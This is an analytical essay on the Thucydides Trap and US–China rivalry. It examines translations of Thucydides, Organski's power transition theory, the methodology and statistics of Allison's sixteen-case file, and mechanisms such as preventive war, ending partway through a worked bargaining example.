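# The Thucydides Trap and the Anglo-German Case in US–China Technological Rivalry

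## What is the Thucydides Trap?

The Thucydides Trap is Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger created when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Since the early 2010s, people have applied the term mostly to China and the United States. The idea comes from a sentence by Thucydides, an Athenian general who lived through the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC) and wrote its history. In Richard Crawley's translation, Thucydides wrote that "the growth of the power of Athens", and the alarm it caused in Sparta, "made war inevitable".

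Athens was the rising power and Sparta the ruling one. Sparta had been the leading land power of the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula of Greece, for about a century, and it headed a league of mostly oligarchic cities. Over roughly fifty years, Athens had led the Greeks against Persia, turned that alliance into an empire and built a navy no other city could match.

A ruling power is the state that leads a region or a domain, such as the seas. A rising power is a state whose relative strength is growing fast enough to threaten that lead. Neither term implies that the state wants to fight. A state can also be both at once. *The Risks and Rewards of Thucydides' History of the Peloponnesian War* (Jaffe, 2017) describes Sparta as pre-eminent on land and Athens as pre-eminent at sea, so Athens already ruled one domain while it was still rising in Greece as a whole.

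### Did Thucydides think the war was inevitable?

Crawley's "inevitable" is a strong translation of the Greek word *ananke*, which means necessity or compulsion. Desch (2022), in *War is a choice, not a trap*, contrasts it with Jeremy Mynott's newer translation, in which the Athenians frightened the Spartans "and so forced them into war". The wording matters because a war that fear pushes a city into is different from one that would have happened whatever anyone did.

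Seth Jaffe, who has written a book on how Thucydides explains the outbreak of the Peloponnesian War, explains necessity through everyday speech. When people say they had no choice, he told Bowdoin College's *Avoiding the Drift to War* (2018), they mean they had "no better or more rational choice", even though they could have done something else. On this reading, the war became necessary once Athens and Sparta could see no alternative to it, though they may have been wrong about that.

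The rest of the passage supports the softer reading. In *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, a case study for the National War College, Misenheimer (2019) notes that Thucydides distinguishes the open grievances (*aitiai*) from the "truest" explanation (*prophasis*), which is Sparta's long-standing fear. The main grievances were Athens's intervention in a quarrel between Corcyra (modern Corfu) and Sparta's ally Corinth, and then a crisis over the city of Potidaea. Misenheimer argues that the war required both the grievances and the fear. The cities might have settled their grievances peacefully if Sparta had not been afraid. Fear alone would not have started a war in 431 BC, though it would have persisted and could have contributed to war over a later quarrel.

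It is hard to see the events that led to the Peloponnesian War as an inevitable progression. After an earthquake struck Sparta in 465 BC, Athens sent troops to help, but the Spartans mistrusted their intentions and sent them home. By 454 Athens had moved its alliance's treasury to Athens and was openly treating the alliance as an empire. Yet the two cities signed a thirty-year peace in 445, and it held for more than a decade. Even just before the war, Sparta told the Athenians that they might prevent it by lifting a decree that barred the city of Megara from their harbours and market, but Athens refused.

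The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner (2023), in *Addressing the China Challenge*, puts much more emphasis on choice. In Allison's account, Athens and Sparta did their best to avoid war, and the Athenian leader Pericles gave in to public pressure. Kirshner says that in Thucydides' own account, Pericles argued for war, rejected compromise and persuaded a cautious public, while Sparta ignored an Athenian offer of arbitration and later admitted that it had been in the wrong. For Kirshner, the real Thucydides Trap is hubris. Athens kept grasping for more until, sixteen years after the war began, it invaded Sicily and suffered a catastrophic defeat.

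Kirshner grants that Thucydides saw the shift in power as a basic cause of the war. Thucydides called Athenian growth and Spartan fear the truest explanation of his war, but he never turned them into a law about what happens whenever one state gains on another. Some critics go further than the text allows. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) cites two classicists, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, for the view that the Greek contains no such trap at all.

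According to Desch, Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international relations at King's College London, argues that Athens's power was not growing before the war. If Lebow is right, the original case of the Thucydides Trap has no rising power, and Sparta's fear needs another explanation. Misenheimer's dates slightly support Lebow's argument, since they put most of the Athenian expansion at least twenty years before the fighting.

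Lebow's broader objection is to neo-realism, which explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2004), he argues that neo-realism distorts political motives and leaves no room for justice. In *What is classical realism*, he complains that Kirshner too reads Thucydides "largely in terms of contemporary realist tropes".

The critics disagree with one another, but most find more causes of war in Thucydides than a change in the balance of power. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* lists anger, pride and hubris among the causes he describes, along with foreign entanglements and domestic politics. Even the famous sentence includes Sparta's fear as well as Athens' growth, and the argument is over how much each contributed to the war.

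### From Wouk's lecture to Allison's book

Before Allison, the American novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a "Thucydidean trap" in a lecture at the US Naval War College on 16 April 1980, which the college's journal printed as *Sadness and Hope* (1980). He was comparing the Cold War to the conflict between Athens and Sparta, which had beaten Persia together and then fallen out, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had after their common victory in the Second World War. Wouk's trap was the old habit of rivalry between great powers, which nuclear weapons had made far deadlier. Allison's is narrower because it requires one power to be gaining on the other.

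Allison's version reached print in January 2011, when David Sanger of the *New York Times* used it in an article on Chinese president Hu Jintao's visit to Washington. Sanger credited Allison with the label and explained it as a "deadly combination of calculation and emotion" that can turn a healthy rivalry into something worse. Allison then argued the case himself in the *Financial Times* in 2012, the *New York Times* in 2013, *The Atlantic* in 2015 and a book, *Destined for War*, in May 2017. Accounts of the phrase's origin now mostly omit Wouk. In *What Is the Thucydides Trap?*, a popular explainer written after Xi Jinping had raised the phrase with three American presidents, Kennedy (2026) says that Allison coined it in 2012.

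*The Thucydides Trap*, an *Atlantic* essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, where Allison's team did its research, gives the standard version of the claim. When relative strength shifts quickly, both sides come under structural stress. The rising state feels entitled to more say and more respect, while the ruling state grows fearful and more determined to defend the existing arrangements. A crisis that would normally pass can then start a war that neither side would have chosen. In his book, Allison writes that this stress makes a violent clash "the rule, not the exception". His team found war in 12 of 16 cases over five centuries, and in 2015 he judged from that record that war between the United States and China in the coming decades was "more likely than not".

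Allison wrote flatly in the essay that war is not inevitable, although the title of his book, *Destined for War*, suggests otherwise. In a definition that Misenheimer quotes, he applies the word "inevitable" to the "discombobulation" that comes with a large shift in power. War is the likely result, but statecraft can avert it if both the ruling and the rising power make "huge, painful adjustments in attitudes and actions". The Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, a summary of the book, gives its purpose as "not to predict the future but to prevent it". The four peaceful cases therefore matter to Allison's argument as much as the twelve wars do, because they are his evidence that leaders can escape the trap.

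Desch finds this muddled. He notes that in some passages of the book clever leaders can escape the trap, while in others Athens and Sparta fell into it despite their best efforts to stay at peace. Allison has admitted to holding "two contradictory ideas" at once. The contradiction seems milder than that, because a claim about odds allows some leaders to withstand a pressure that overcomes most.

Allison takes his motto from Crawley's translation, in which Thucydides calls the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Allison does not believe a US–China war is inevitable, so the weaker translation would suit his argument better. Jaffe, a former research assistant of Allison's, disagrees with him about the Greek but, on roughly this basis, endorses his plea to avoid needless strategic errors as "soundly Thucydidean".

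### Organski's power transition theory

Political scientists had been studying nearly the same thing since 1958, when A.F.K. Organski published the textbook *World Politics*. In his power transition theory, the world's states form a pyramid. The dominant state is at the top and has built an international order, a set of rules and norms that benefits itself and its friends. Below it are the other great powers, only some of which are content with that order.

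Organski argued that peace is safest when the dominant state and its satisfied partners are far ahead, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. This contradicted the common view that evenly matched powers keep each other in check. He expected the challenger to start the war. Later researchers defined parity, or rough equality, as beginning when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the dominant state's strength, usually measured by economic output.

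In *Roundtable XII-2*, a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) discuss how this theory relates to Allison's. Chan criticises both theories. Patrick Rhamey, one of the reviewers, states the theory in terms of probability. Parity and dissatisfaction each make war more likely, and the two together make it more likely still, but never certain. He adds that catching up does not by itself make a state dissatisfied with the rules under which it rose.

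Allison differs from Organski on this point. In the *Atlantic* essay, he describes grievance as growing with power. As Athens became stronger, it also became more conscious of past injustices and quicker to notice disrespect. Allison does not separately test whether the rising power objects to the existing order. Jack Levy, another of the reviewers, illustrates the difference with the United States of the late nineteenth century, which overtook Britain without a war. If the Americans were broadly satisfied with the British-led order, as power transition theorists maintain, Organski's theory would predict the peace, whereas Allison treats it as one of the exceptions.

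Researchers have no agreed way to measure dissatisfaction, which weakens the extra condition. They have tried comparing states' alliances and the interest rates at which states borrow. Levy reports that each attempt has drawn substantial objections and that tests of the theory rarely include the condition. Unless dissatisfaction is measured beforehand, researchers can too easily conclude from a peaceful transition that the challenger must have been satisfied.

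The overlap between the two ideas has caused some bad feeling. Levy finds it surprising that Allison's project does not acknowledge the earlier research. Tadeusz Kugler, also in the roundtable, writes more bluntly of a "rebranding of near seventy years of research". He says Allison's book can look like a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger* (Organski and Jacek Kugler, 1980) that uses almost the same countries as examples, defines its terms more loosely and does not cite the earlier book. He adds that *The War Ledger* cited Allison's work and that Allison knew Organski personally.

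Tadeusz Kugler works in Organski's tradition and so has a stake in the matter. Levy is a critic of power transition theory, so his milder version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. But Kugler himself asks whether a book for the general public needs to cite scholars as fully as an academic one does, and Jonathan DiCicco, who introduces the roundtable, points out that Robert Gilpin's well-known 1981 book on wars between leading powers mentioned Organski only once, in a footnote. The lapse is mainly a failure to give credit, but someone who knows only *Destined for War* could also easily miss that scholars have spent decades testing a closely related claim and arguing over the results.

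### Why Britain and Germany?

Allison had already paired Athens with Germany in his 2012 article, and in the *Atlantic* essay, a century after the First World War, he made Britain and Germany his main warning for Washington and Beijing. The parallel is attractive because a fast-growing industrial economy was building a fleet against the leading sea power, and the two countries fought despite close trade and a German emperor who was the British king's cousin and professed to adore England. Allison also cited a 1907 memorandum that seemed to restate Thucydides. In it, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe asked whether Germany's pursuit of supremacy threatened England's existence. Allison, following Henry Kissinger, takes the memorandum to mean that German capability was a danger to Britain whatever Germany intended.

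## How were the sixteen cases chosen, and what do they show?

The rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is one of sixteen in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. Allison concludes from these cases that a rising power's challenge usually ends in war. They run from Portugal and Spain in the 1490s to Germany's position in Europe since reunification.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
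|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Habsburg–Valois wars, 1519–59 |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Habsburg wars, 1526–1699 |
| First half of 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War (Swedish part, 1630–48) |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch wars, 1652–74 |
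| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 |
| Late 18th and early 19th century | Great Britain | France | Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, 1792–1815 |
| Mid-19th century | France (land), Britain (sea) | Russia | Crimean War, 1853–56 |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 |
| Late 19th and early 20th century | China and Russia | Japan | Wars with China, 1894–95, and Russia, 1904–05 |
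| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War, 1914–18 |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | Second World War, 1939–45 |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War, 1941–45 |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s–present | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

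Each entry has a short history and footnotes, so readers can see how the team reached its verdict. Several of the problems below come from those histories.

### How the team built the list

Allison's team explains how it chose the cases in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. It started with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and surveys by political scientists, including Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. It noted every case in which these writers described competition between a major rising power and a major ruling one, then compared their views with the leading accounts of it. Where historians differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*, a multi-volume reference work, to avoid "original or idiosyncratic interpretations" of its own.

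The cause under study is a rapid shift in the balance of power between a ruling state and a rival that could displace it. The effect is war, which the team defines, following the widely used Correlates of War Project data set, as a military conflict that causes at least 1,000 deaths a year. The team cites that data set only for wars since 1816, and seven of the sixteen cases are older. Six of those seven ended in war, and all six wars were big enough to leave little doubt that they meet the definition.

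By the team's count, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria. They appear to be the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, Japan's wars with China and Russia, and the two world wars. This does not contradict Allison, because the count measures how often wars come from power shifts, while he asks how often power shifts lead to war. Although the six include the two worst wars of the twentieth century, the Trap does not help explain the other 89, which had different origins.

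Allison's list of cases has changed over time. In a review of *Destined for War* for the US Army War College's journal, MacDougall (2017) traced the totals through Allison's writings. Allison reported war in 11 of 15 cases in 2012 and 2013, and in 12 of 16 by 2015. Between that year's *Atlantic* article and the book, the team replaced one peaceful case with another, which left the total unchanged. MacDougall thinks the warning is valuable, but he observes that "12 of 16" sounds more scientific than it is.

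### Is it the "entire universe of cases"?

The team says it sought "the entire universe of cases" since 1500, not a representative sample. This is its main defence against the charge of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. The team quotes a handbook of political methodology to support its argument that the problem cannot arise if no cases are left out.

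The defence works only if the list is complete, and the team's own website gave reason to doubt that. MacDougall found a page there with 14 further candidates for a second phase of the project, seven of which had ended in war. If all 14 were added, the total would be 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent. Some may not belong, since the second phase also covers regional contests and states below the first rank. But the main list already includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs in northern Europe, so being regional does not seem enough to disqualify a contest.

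The political scientist Steve Chan, whose book on the Trap was the subject of the 2020 roundtable, has pressed this point hardest. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan (2021) names several overtakings that Allison leaves out, none of which led to war. At least economically, Germany overtook Russia, Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany, and China has since overtaken all five. Allison's list does include Germany since the 1990s, which, according to its entry, rose mainly by economic means and chose not to build up its army to match. Its inclusion makes it less convincing for Allison's team to answer Chan that a larger economy is not by itself a threat to displace anyone.

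Some of the other omitted cases would support Allison's argument. In a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Chan asked why Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs is on the list when Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866, is not. He also noted the absence of the Spanish-American War of 1898, between a rising state and a declining one. Adding both would bring the share of cases that ended in war to 14 of 18, or 78 per cent. Chan said the Crimean War was missing too, but it is on the list. His examples show that an informed reader using the same definitions could draw up a noticeably different list.

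A more general reason to expect peaceful cases to be missing is that the team found its cases by reading what historians had written about rivalries, and historians write much more about those that ended in war. Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* and Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* both have war in their titles. A peaceful power shift might get only a sentence about trade figures, or no mention at all. Siverson and Ward, in *The Long Peace*, cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis's complaint that students of international politics have a "curious bias" towards studying what happened over what did not. Following the leading histories protects the selection from the team's own prejudices, but it doesn't correct for historians' greater attention to war.

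In one respect Allison did better than his predecessors. Chan reports that Organski and Jacek Kugler chose four wars for *The War Ledger* and asked whether a power shift had accompanied each. They could not have found a peaceful transition this way. Allison looked for rivalries instead and found four that ended without war.

### Who was ruling and who was rising?

The team concedes that there are "no agreed-upon metrics of national power" and says it uses "rise" and "rule" as historians conventionally do. A New York University group that worked through the project's method noted that the project never sets a formal test for either word.

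The evidence of a rise differs from case to case. Sweden's army grew from 15,000 to 45,000 men in forty years, and England's fleet grew from 39 major ships to 80 in two years. Prussia's population went from a third of France's to almost four-fifths, and Japan's national product almost tripled between 1885 and 1899. These changes are all real, but there is no common threshold for how fast or how large a shift has to be. Without one, the team cannot search systematically for states that grew just as quickly without going to war.

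A common measure of power would not settle everything. Chan points out that the best-known index of national capabilities, which includes steel output, energy use and numbers of soldiers, shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States shortly before the Soviet collapse. The case file's account of the Cold War mentions a popular 1960s economics textbook that projected Soviet output would pass American output by the mid-1980s, which never happened. The Soviet Union counts as a challenger partly because Americans expected it to catch up.

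The team treats such perceptions as part of the explanation, as Thucydides did with Sparta's fear. Including them is reasonable, but it worsens the selection problem. After a war, historians search the archives for evidence of who feared whom, and they usually find some. Fears that did not lead to war are less well documented. A researcher who identifies threatened ruling powers by their recorded alarm will therefore tend to find the ones that fought.

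The same state can also appear in different roles. The Habsburgs are the rising power against France from 1519 and the ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526, both under Charles V. The table lists Russia among the powers supporting Britain's position in 1914, while the accompanying text describes a second Thucydides Trap in which Russia was the rising power and Germany the ruling one. Perhaps a state can be both, as Athens was. But if a coder can assign either role to most great powers at most times, most wars between great powers will fit the pattern.

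The entries also group states and wars in different ways. Japan's wars with China and Russia, ten years apart, count as one case, while the Second World War counts as two. Chan adds that Russia and Japan were both rising in 1904, so their war does not clearly fit the pattern. None of these decisions is absurd, and the grouping makes little difference to the share of cases that ended in war. Splitting Japan's case in two would give 13 wars in 17 cases, or 76 per cent, and merging the two Second World War entries would give 11 in 15, or 73 per cent.

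Another difficulty is that the list mixes contests for world leadership with contests over a region. The team openly allows for this, since a ruling power may lead either an area or a domain. Four of the seven contests whose domain is listed as at least partly global ended in war, compared with eight of the nine others, which concern Europe or East Asia. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so it may mean nothing. But if the rivalry between the United States and China is regarded as global, the nearest comparison group has a war rate of 57 per cent and contains only seven cases.

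### What can 12 out of 16 tell us?

Twelve of the 16 cases, or 75 per cent, ended in war. That figure is exact as a description of the team's list, but Allison uses it to judge the chances of war in a 17th case. This requires treating the 16 cases as a sample of whatever general process produces war or peace, and 16 observations give only a rough estimate of such a process.

Twelve wars in 16 cases give only a loose estimate of the underlying chance of war. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well with small samples, runs from about 51 to 90 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level. If each rivalry were an independent draw with the same chance of war, any true rate in that range would be reasonably compatible with the 12 wars observed. The range only just supports Allison's 2015 judgement that war between the United States and China was "more likely than not", since its lower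 end is just above 50 per cent.

The cases are also far from independent. England or Britain appears in eight of them. The Habsburgs appear in three of the first four, and two of those entries are connected because France sought an Ottoman alliance against the Habsburgs. The Second World War grew partly out of the settlement of the First. Because of these overlaps, the list contains less information than sixteen independent cases would. Exactly how much less is unknown, but if the list were equivalent to eight independent cases with the same share of wars, the interval would widen to about 41 to 93 per cent.

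The assumption that the underlying chance of war stayed constant also looks doubtful. Before 1945, 12 of the 14 rivalries (86 per cent) ended in war; after 1945, neither of the two did. If the four peaceful outcomes were scattered at random across the sixteen cases, both post-war cases would be peaceful one time in twenty. This suggests that the chance changed, though two cases are hardly conclusive. The change would fit a wider pattern, since Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, counts no wars between great powers since 1945, apparently not treating China as a great power when it fought the United States in Korea in 1950. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, and according to the case file, most historians credit them with keeping the Cold War cold.

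If something fundamental did change in 1945, we can learn little about Washington and Beijing from the older cases, and not much from the newer ones either. There are only two newer cases, neither of which ended in war, and the Wilson interval for the rate of war runs from 0 to 66 per cent. Allison could reasonably reply that human fear and pride did not change in 1945, but he would then have to explain why the older rate should still apply when war has become so much more destructive.

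The number of wars also depends on a few disputed cases. Portugal fought Castile and Aragon from 1475 to 1479 over whether those two kingdoms would stay united. The team does not count this war because, in its view, Portugal was trying to claim Castile as an inheritance, not reacting to a rising Spain. That is defensible, although the war's outcome decided whether there would be a united Spain to fear. The team also treats Korea as a proxy war and so counts the Cold War as peaceful. Someone who disagreed on both points would count 14 wars in 16 cases.

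Other doubts would instead lower the share of cases that ended in war. According to the case file, the Crimean War exposed the "latent weakness" behind Russia's rise, so Russia may not have been gaining on anyone. Chan regards Pearl Harbor as an attack by a state that was much weaker than its target and not about to overtake it. Removing those two wars lowers the share only slightly. Adding the peaceful overtakings that Chan names lowers it more, by an amount that depends on how we count them. They make three cases if we count by rising power, as the case file usually does, and nine if we count every pair.

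| Version of the list | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Portugal–Spain and the Cold War recoded as wars | 14 of 16 | 88% |
| Crimean War and Pacific War removed | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Chan's peaceful overtakings added as three cases | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| The same overtakings added as nine pairs | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| The team's 14 further candidates added | 19 of 30 | 63% |

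Most of these versions still show war in a majority of cases. The exact share means little, but the impression that rivalries of this kind have often turned violent remains after considerable adjustment.

The figure of 75 per cent is the share of rivalries that included a war at some point, but some of the rivalries lasted a few years and others lasted generations. The Ottoman entry covers wars spread over 173 years, and the one between France and a rising Britain covers four wars in 74 years. Over a period that long, two early modern empires with a common frontier would probably have fought over something. Because the figure is not a rate per decade, it does not give the odds of war in "the decades ahead", the period Allison had in mind in 2015.

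### The missing comparison

Even if we accept the list exactly as it stands, it does not show that power shifts make war more likely. For that, we would also need to know how often great-power rivals fought when their relative strength was steady, and the list includes no such cases. If those rivals went to war in 30 per cent of cases over similar periods, a power shift would look very dangerous. If they did so in 75 per cent, the same rate as on the list, it would seem to make no difference.

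States also fight without a power transition. Chan cites the Korean War, which China and the United States fought long before anyone spoke of one overtaking the other. He also mentions Britain's and France's Opium Wars against China and the American war against Mexico, in which strong states attacked weak or declining ones. He argues that because the list excludes such wars by design, we cannot use it to judge whether war is more likely when a challenger catches up or when a dominant state has no equal.

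Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, examined a data set of wars since 1648 and found no support for power transition theory. Rising, great and dominant powers went to war far more often for standing than for security or material interest. This is useful evidence against the idea that fear of being overtaken is the usual motive. But a data set of wars has the opposite problem to Allison's, because it leaves out the power shifts that ended peacefully, so neither can give us the comparison we want.

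Cause and effect may also run in both directions, since, as Chan notes, wars change the balance of power as well as result from changes in it. The case file contains many examples. The Ottomans doubled their territory and tax revenue by conquering the Mamluk Empire. Sweden grew through wars with Denmark, Russia and Poland. Much of Prussia's gain on France came from territory it annexed in the 1860s, when it beat Denmark and Austria. States that rise by conquest are likely to fight again, whether or not a ruling power feels threatened. A fair test would have to separate them from states that grew mainly at home, which the case file does not do.

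### How does Allison answer his critics?

Allison's book has an appendix, "Seven Straw Men", that answers seven common criticisms. Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* quotes the fifth, that the case file is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. Allison replies "Agreed" and says his purpose is "to explore a phenomenon", not to propose iron laws or assemble a data set for statisticians.

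Hanania finds this reply maddening, and he has a point. Critics complain that sixteen cases, with no allowance for other causes, tell us very little about one particular rivalry. Hardly any accuse Allison of proposing an iron law. Hanania, a fierce opponent of American military commitments abroad, also accuses the whole field of supplying theories to order, which does not follow from that complaint. But he is right that Allison cannot agree that the list is too small to show a regularity and also cite "the historical record" as grounds for thinking war more likely than not. The Belfer Center still introduces the project by calling war "the most likely outcome" of a rising power's challenge.

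Other writers have treated Allison's four peaceful cases out of sixteen as a general rate. Cato Unbound's *Maintaining America's Position Is the Real Goal* (2018) cites his work as showing that a peaceful transition "only occurs in 25% of relevant cases", even though the essay is sceptical of his priorities and argues that the United States should try to avoid a transition altogether.

The team's response on missing cases is more appealing. It calls the list a work in progress, publishes its sources, invites additions and says it is looking for quantitative measures of rise and rule. This is to its credit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim to have the entire universe of cases already. Although a list open to revision can be a good starting point for research, it cannot prove that selection bias does not arise.

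Allison's more modest claim holds up much better. Rapid shifts in power have preceded several of the worst wars in modern history, leaders at the time often worried about those shifts, and some rivals nevertheless avoided fighting. These observations don't depend on the percentage of cases that ended in war, and they are enough to make a power shift a plausible danger and to justify studying particular cases.

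MacDougall suggests taking the list apart and comparing each case with the present in detail, including the differences. He points out that two of the peaceful cases seem to recommend opposite policies. Britain gave way to the United States on one dispute after another, whereas the United States opposed the Soviet Union for four decades by every means short of direct war. He would also look at outcomes other than war. Bismarck wanted a war with France in 1870 and got a united Germany out of it, so it is odd to say that he fell into a trap. The New York University group would go further and measure the quality of relations between the two states instead of whether they went to war. That would be harder to code than a death toll, but it would capture the near misses and gradual reconciliations that are lost when a case is coded only as "no war".

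## Why would a shift in power lead to war?

A list of cases does not show how a shift in relative strength leads to a decision to fight. Allison's explanation is structural stress, which makes the rising power more ambitious and the ruling power more fearful. Both reactions are plausible, but a fearful state can arm, find allies or make concessions instead of fighting, and an ambitious one can wait. Structural stress alone does not explain which side attacks, when, or why it prefers war to a deal.

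### Four routes from a power shift to war

At least four mechanisms could connect a power shift with a war, and more than one may be at work at once.

| Mechanism | Who starts the war | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by an impatient rising power | The rising power | Around the time it catches up; researchers disagree on whether before or after |
| Preventive war | The declining power, by attacking or by provoking an attack | While it still expects to win |
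| Conflict over status | Either side | At any point, often after a slight or a challenge to rank |
| Entanglement through allies | An ally, or an ally's enemy | When a local quarrel turns violent |

In the simplest explanation, which was Organski's, a dissatisfied rising power attacks to speed up its rise, so that it can rewrite the international rules and collect the benefits it believes it has earned. But a state that is gaining on its rival will have better odds if it waits. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy quotes the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to bide one's time, and points out that Organski himself thought it "foolish" for the challenger to attack while it was still weaker.

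*Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon's 1995 article behind much of the later research, suggests that a rising power may fight rather than wait if others underestimate it, because war can prove how strong it has become. Japan's war with Russia in 1904 shows how hard it is to prove this peacefully. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they saw little need to compromise over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

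In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". He separates it from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. A state with a preventive motive may prefer to provoke its rival into firing first, so that it escapes the blame. On Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

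Taylor's sweeping claim raises an awkward question about Allison's labels. The Belfer Center lists Japan as the rising power in both 1904 and 1941, and Japan attacked both times. Levy attributes both attacks to Japan's fear of falling behind. In 1904 its leaders worried about the Trans-Siberian Railway, Russia's growing Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. In 1941 they were short of resources and could not keep up with the American economy. If Levy is right, the state that Allison calls rising fought because it expected its position to get worse, not because it was impatient to rise.

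States can come into conflict over status without predicting how strong each will become. A rising power may resent its rivals' refusal to treat it as an equal, and a ruling power may cling to a rank it is losing. Chan argues that envy, anger, resentment and arrogance, as well as fear, could be the missing explanation of how power shifts lead to war. In DiCicco and colleagues, Levy finds this plausible, most likely in combination with other mechanisms. These emotions would help explain why rising powers sometimes attack too early, and why declining ones gamble on wars they may well lose. The explanation also fits Lebow's finding that powers have fought for standing far more often than for security. But emotions can account for an attack by either side at almost any time, so they do little to explain when a power shift becomes dangerous.

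Through entanglement, a smaller ally's quarrel can draw in a great power, which then loses control of when it goes to war. The great power joins because it fears losing the alliance, and that loss would hurt most if it is already losing ground. Sparta's war with Athens grew partly out of its ally Corinth's quarrel with Corcyra. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* argues that alliances have historically dragged states into wars they did not choose. It concludes that the Trap is weakening as the United States loosens its commitments and China avoids binding ones. But alliances can also make war less likely. As Levy notes, a declining state has less reason to fight now if it can find allies against a stronger rival. Looser alliances might therefore reduce the risk of entanglement but increase the risk of preventive war.

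### Does war come before or after the overtaking?

Researchers in Organski's tradition expect the challenger to start the war, but have differed on when. In 1958 Organski, relying on a handful of cases from the 1930s, argued that the challenger attacks before it catches up. In 1980, after a more thorough study, he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks after it has moved ahead. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy finds both views within a few pages of a 2000 book by Ronald Tammen and other supporters of the theory. They write that an overtaking creates the conditions for war because it gives the challenger a fair chance of winning. Later they report research showing that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards.

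Rhamey replies in the same roundtable that the timing is not part of the theory's core, which holds only that parity makes war more likely. He also cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke as evidence that dominant states are less likely to strike first than challengers that have already overtaken them.

His defence makes the theory hard to disprove. If wars before, during and after an overtaking all count in its favour, few wars between rivals of similar strength could count against it. The timing also affects what leaders should do. If challengers attack once they are ahead, the ruling power should concentrate on deterring them. But if the danger is that a declining power will attack while it is still ahead, the rising power should concentrate on reassuring it.

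Tammen and his co-authors argue that a ruling power has reason to avoid preventive war, because attacking would break the rules it wrote and might split its allies. Levy is not persuaded, and asks why allies who like the existing order would worry more about a broken rule than about a new dominant power with its own rules. He treats an attack by the rising power and a preventive war by the ruling power as alternative ways a power shift can lead to war, and complains that both the theory's supporters and its critics have paid far too little attention to who starts these wars.

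### Why can't the two states make a deal?

Preventive war has the most developed theory of the four mechanisms, and it starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on each side's odds of winning should both be better off dividing the prize in line with those odds than fighting over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this is true even when the prize can't be divided, since the states could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the fighting.

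Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to make such a deal. They may hide or exaggerate their strength in the hope of better terms, which makes it hard to find a bargain that both will accept. Or they may see a bargain that suits both but have no way to make each other keep it, which is called a commitment problem. No higher authority can enforce agreements between great powers, so each can rely on the other's promise only if the other will still have an interest in keeping it.

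When power is shifting, the rising state cannot credibly promise moderation. While it is weak, it would gladly make that promise to avoid a war, but both sides know it will demand more once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. This commitment problem arises even if the rival is not unusually greedy or secretive, and even if both states understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid a war.

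### A worked example

A two-period example, much simpler than Fearon's and Powell's models, shows how this works. A ruling state and a rising state have to divide a prize worth 1, such as the revenue of a disputed province, in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole prize in both periods, and each side loses c from the fighting. The ruling state's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and a lower p2 in the second. In each period the rising state makes an offer, which the ruling state can accept or answer with war.

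If the ruling state fights now, it has a probability p1 of winning prizes worth 2, and it loses c by fighting. The expected value of war now is therefore 2p1 − c.

In the second period, only one prize remains, and fighting for it would be worth p2 − c to the ruling state. The rising state will offer just enough to match that, or nothing if p2 − c is below zero. In the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, p2 − c) to the ruling state, where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. If war in the first period is worth more than that, no offer can prevent it.

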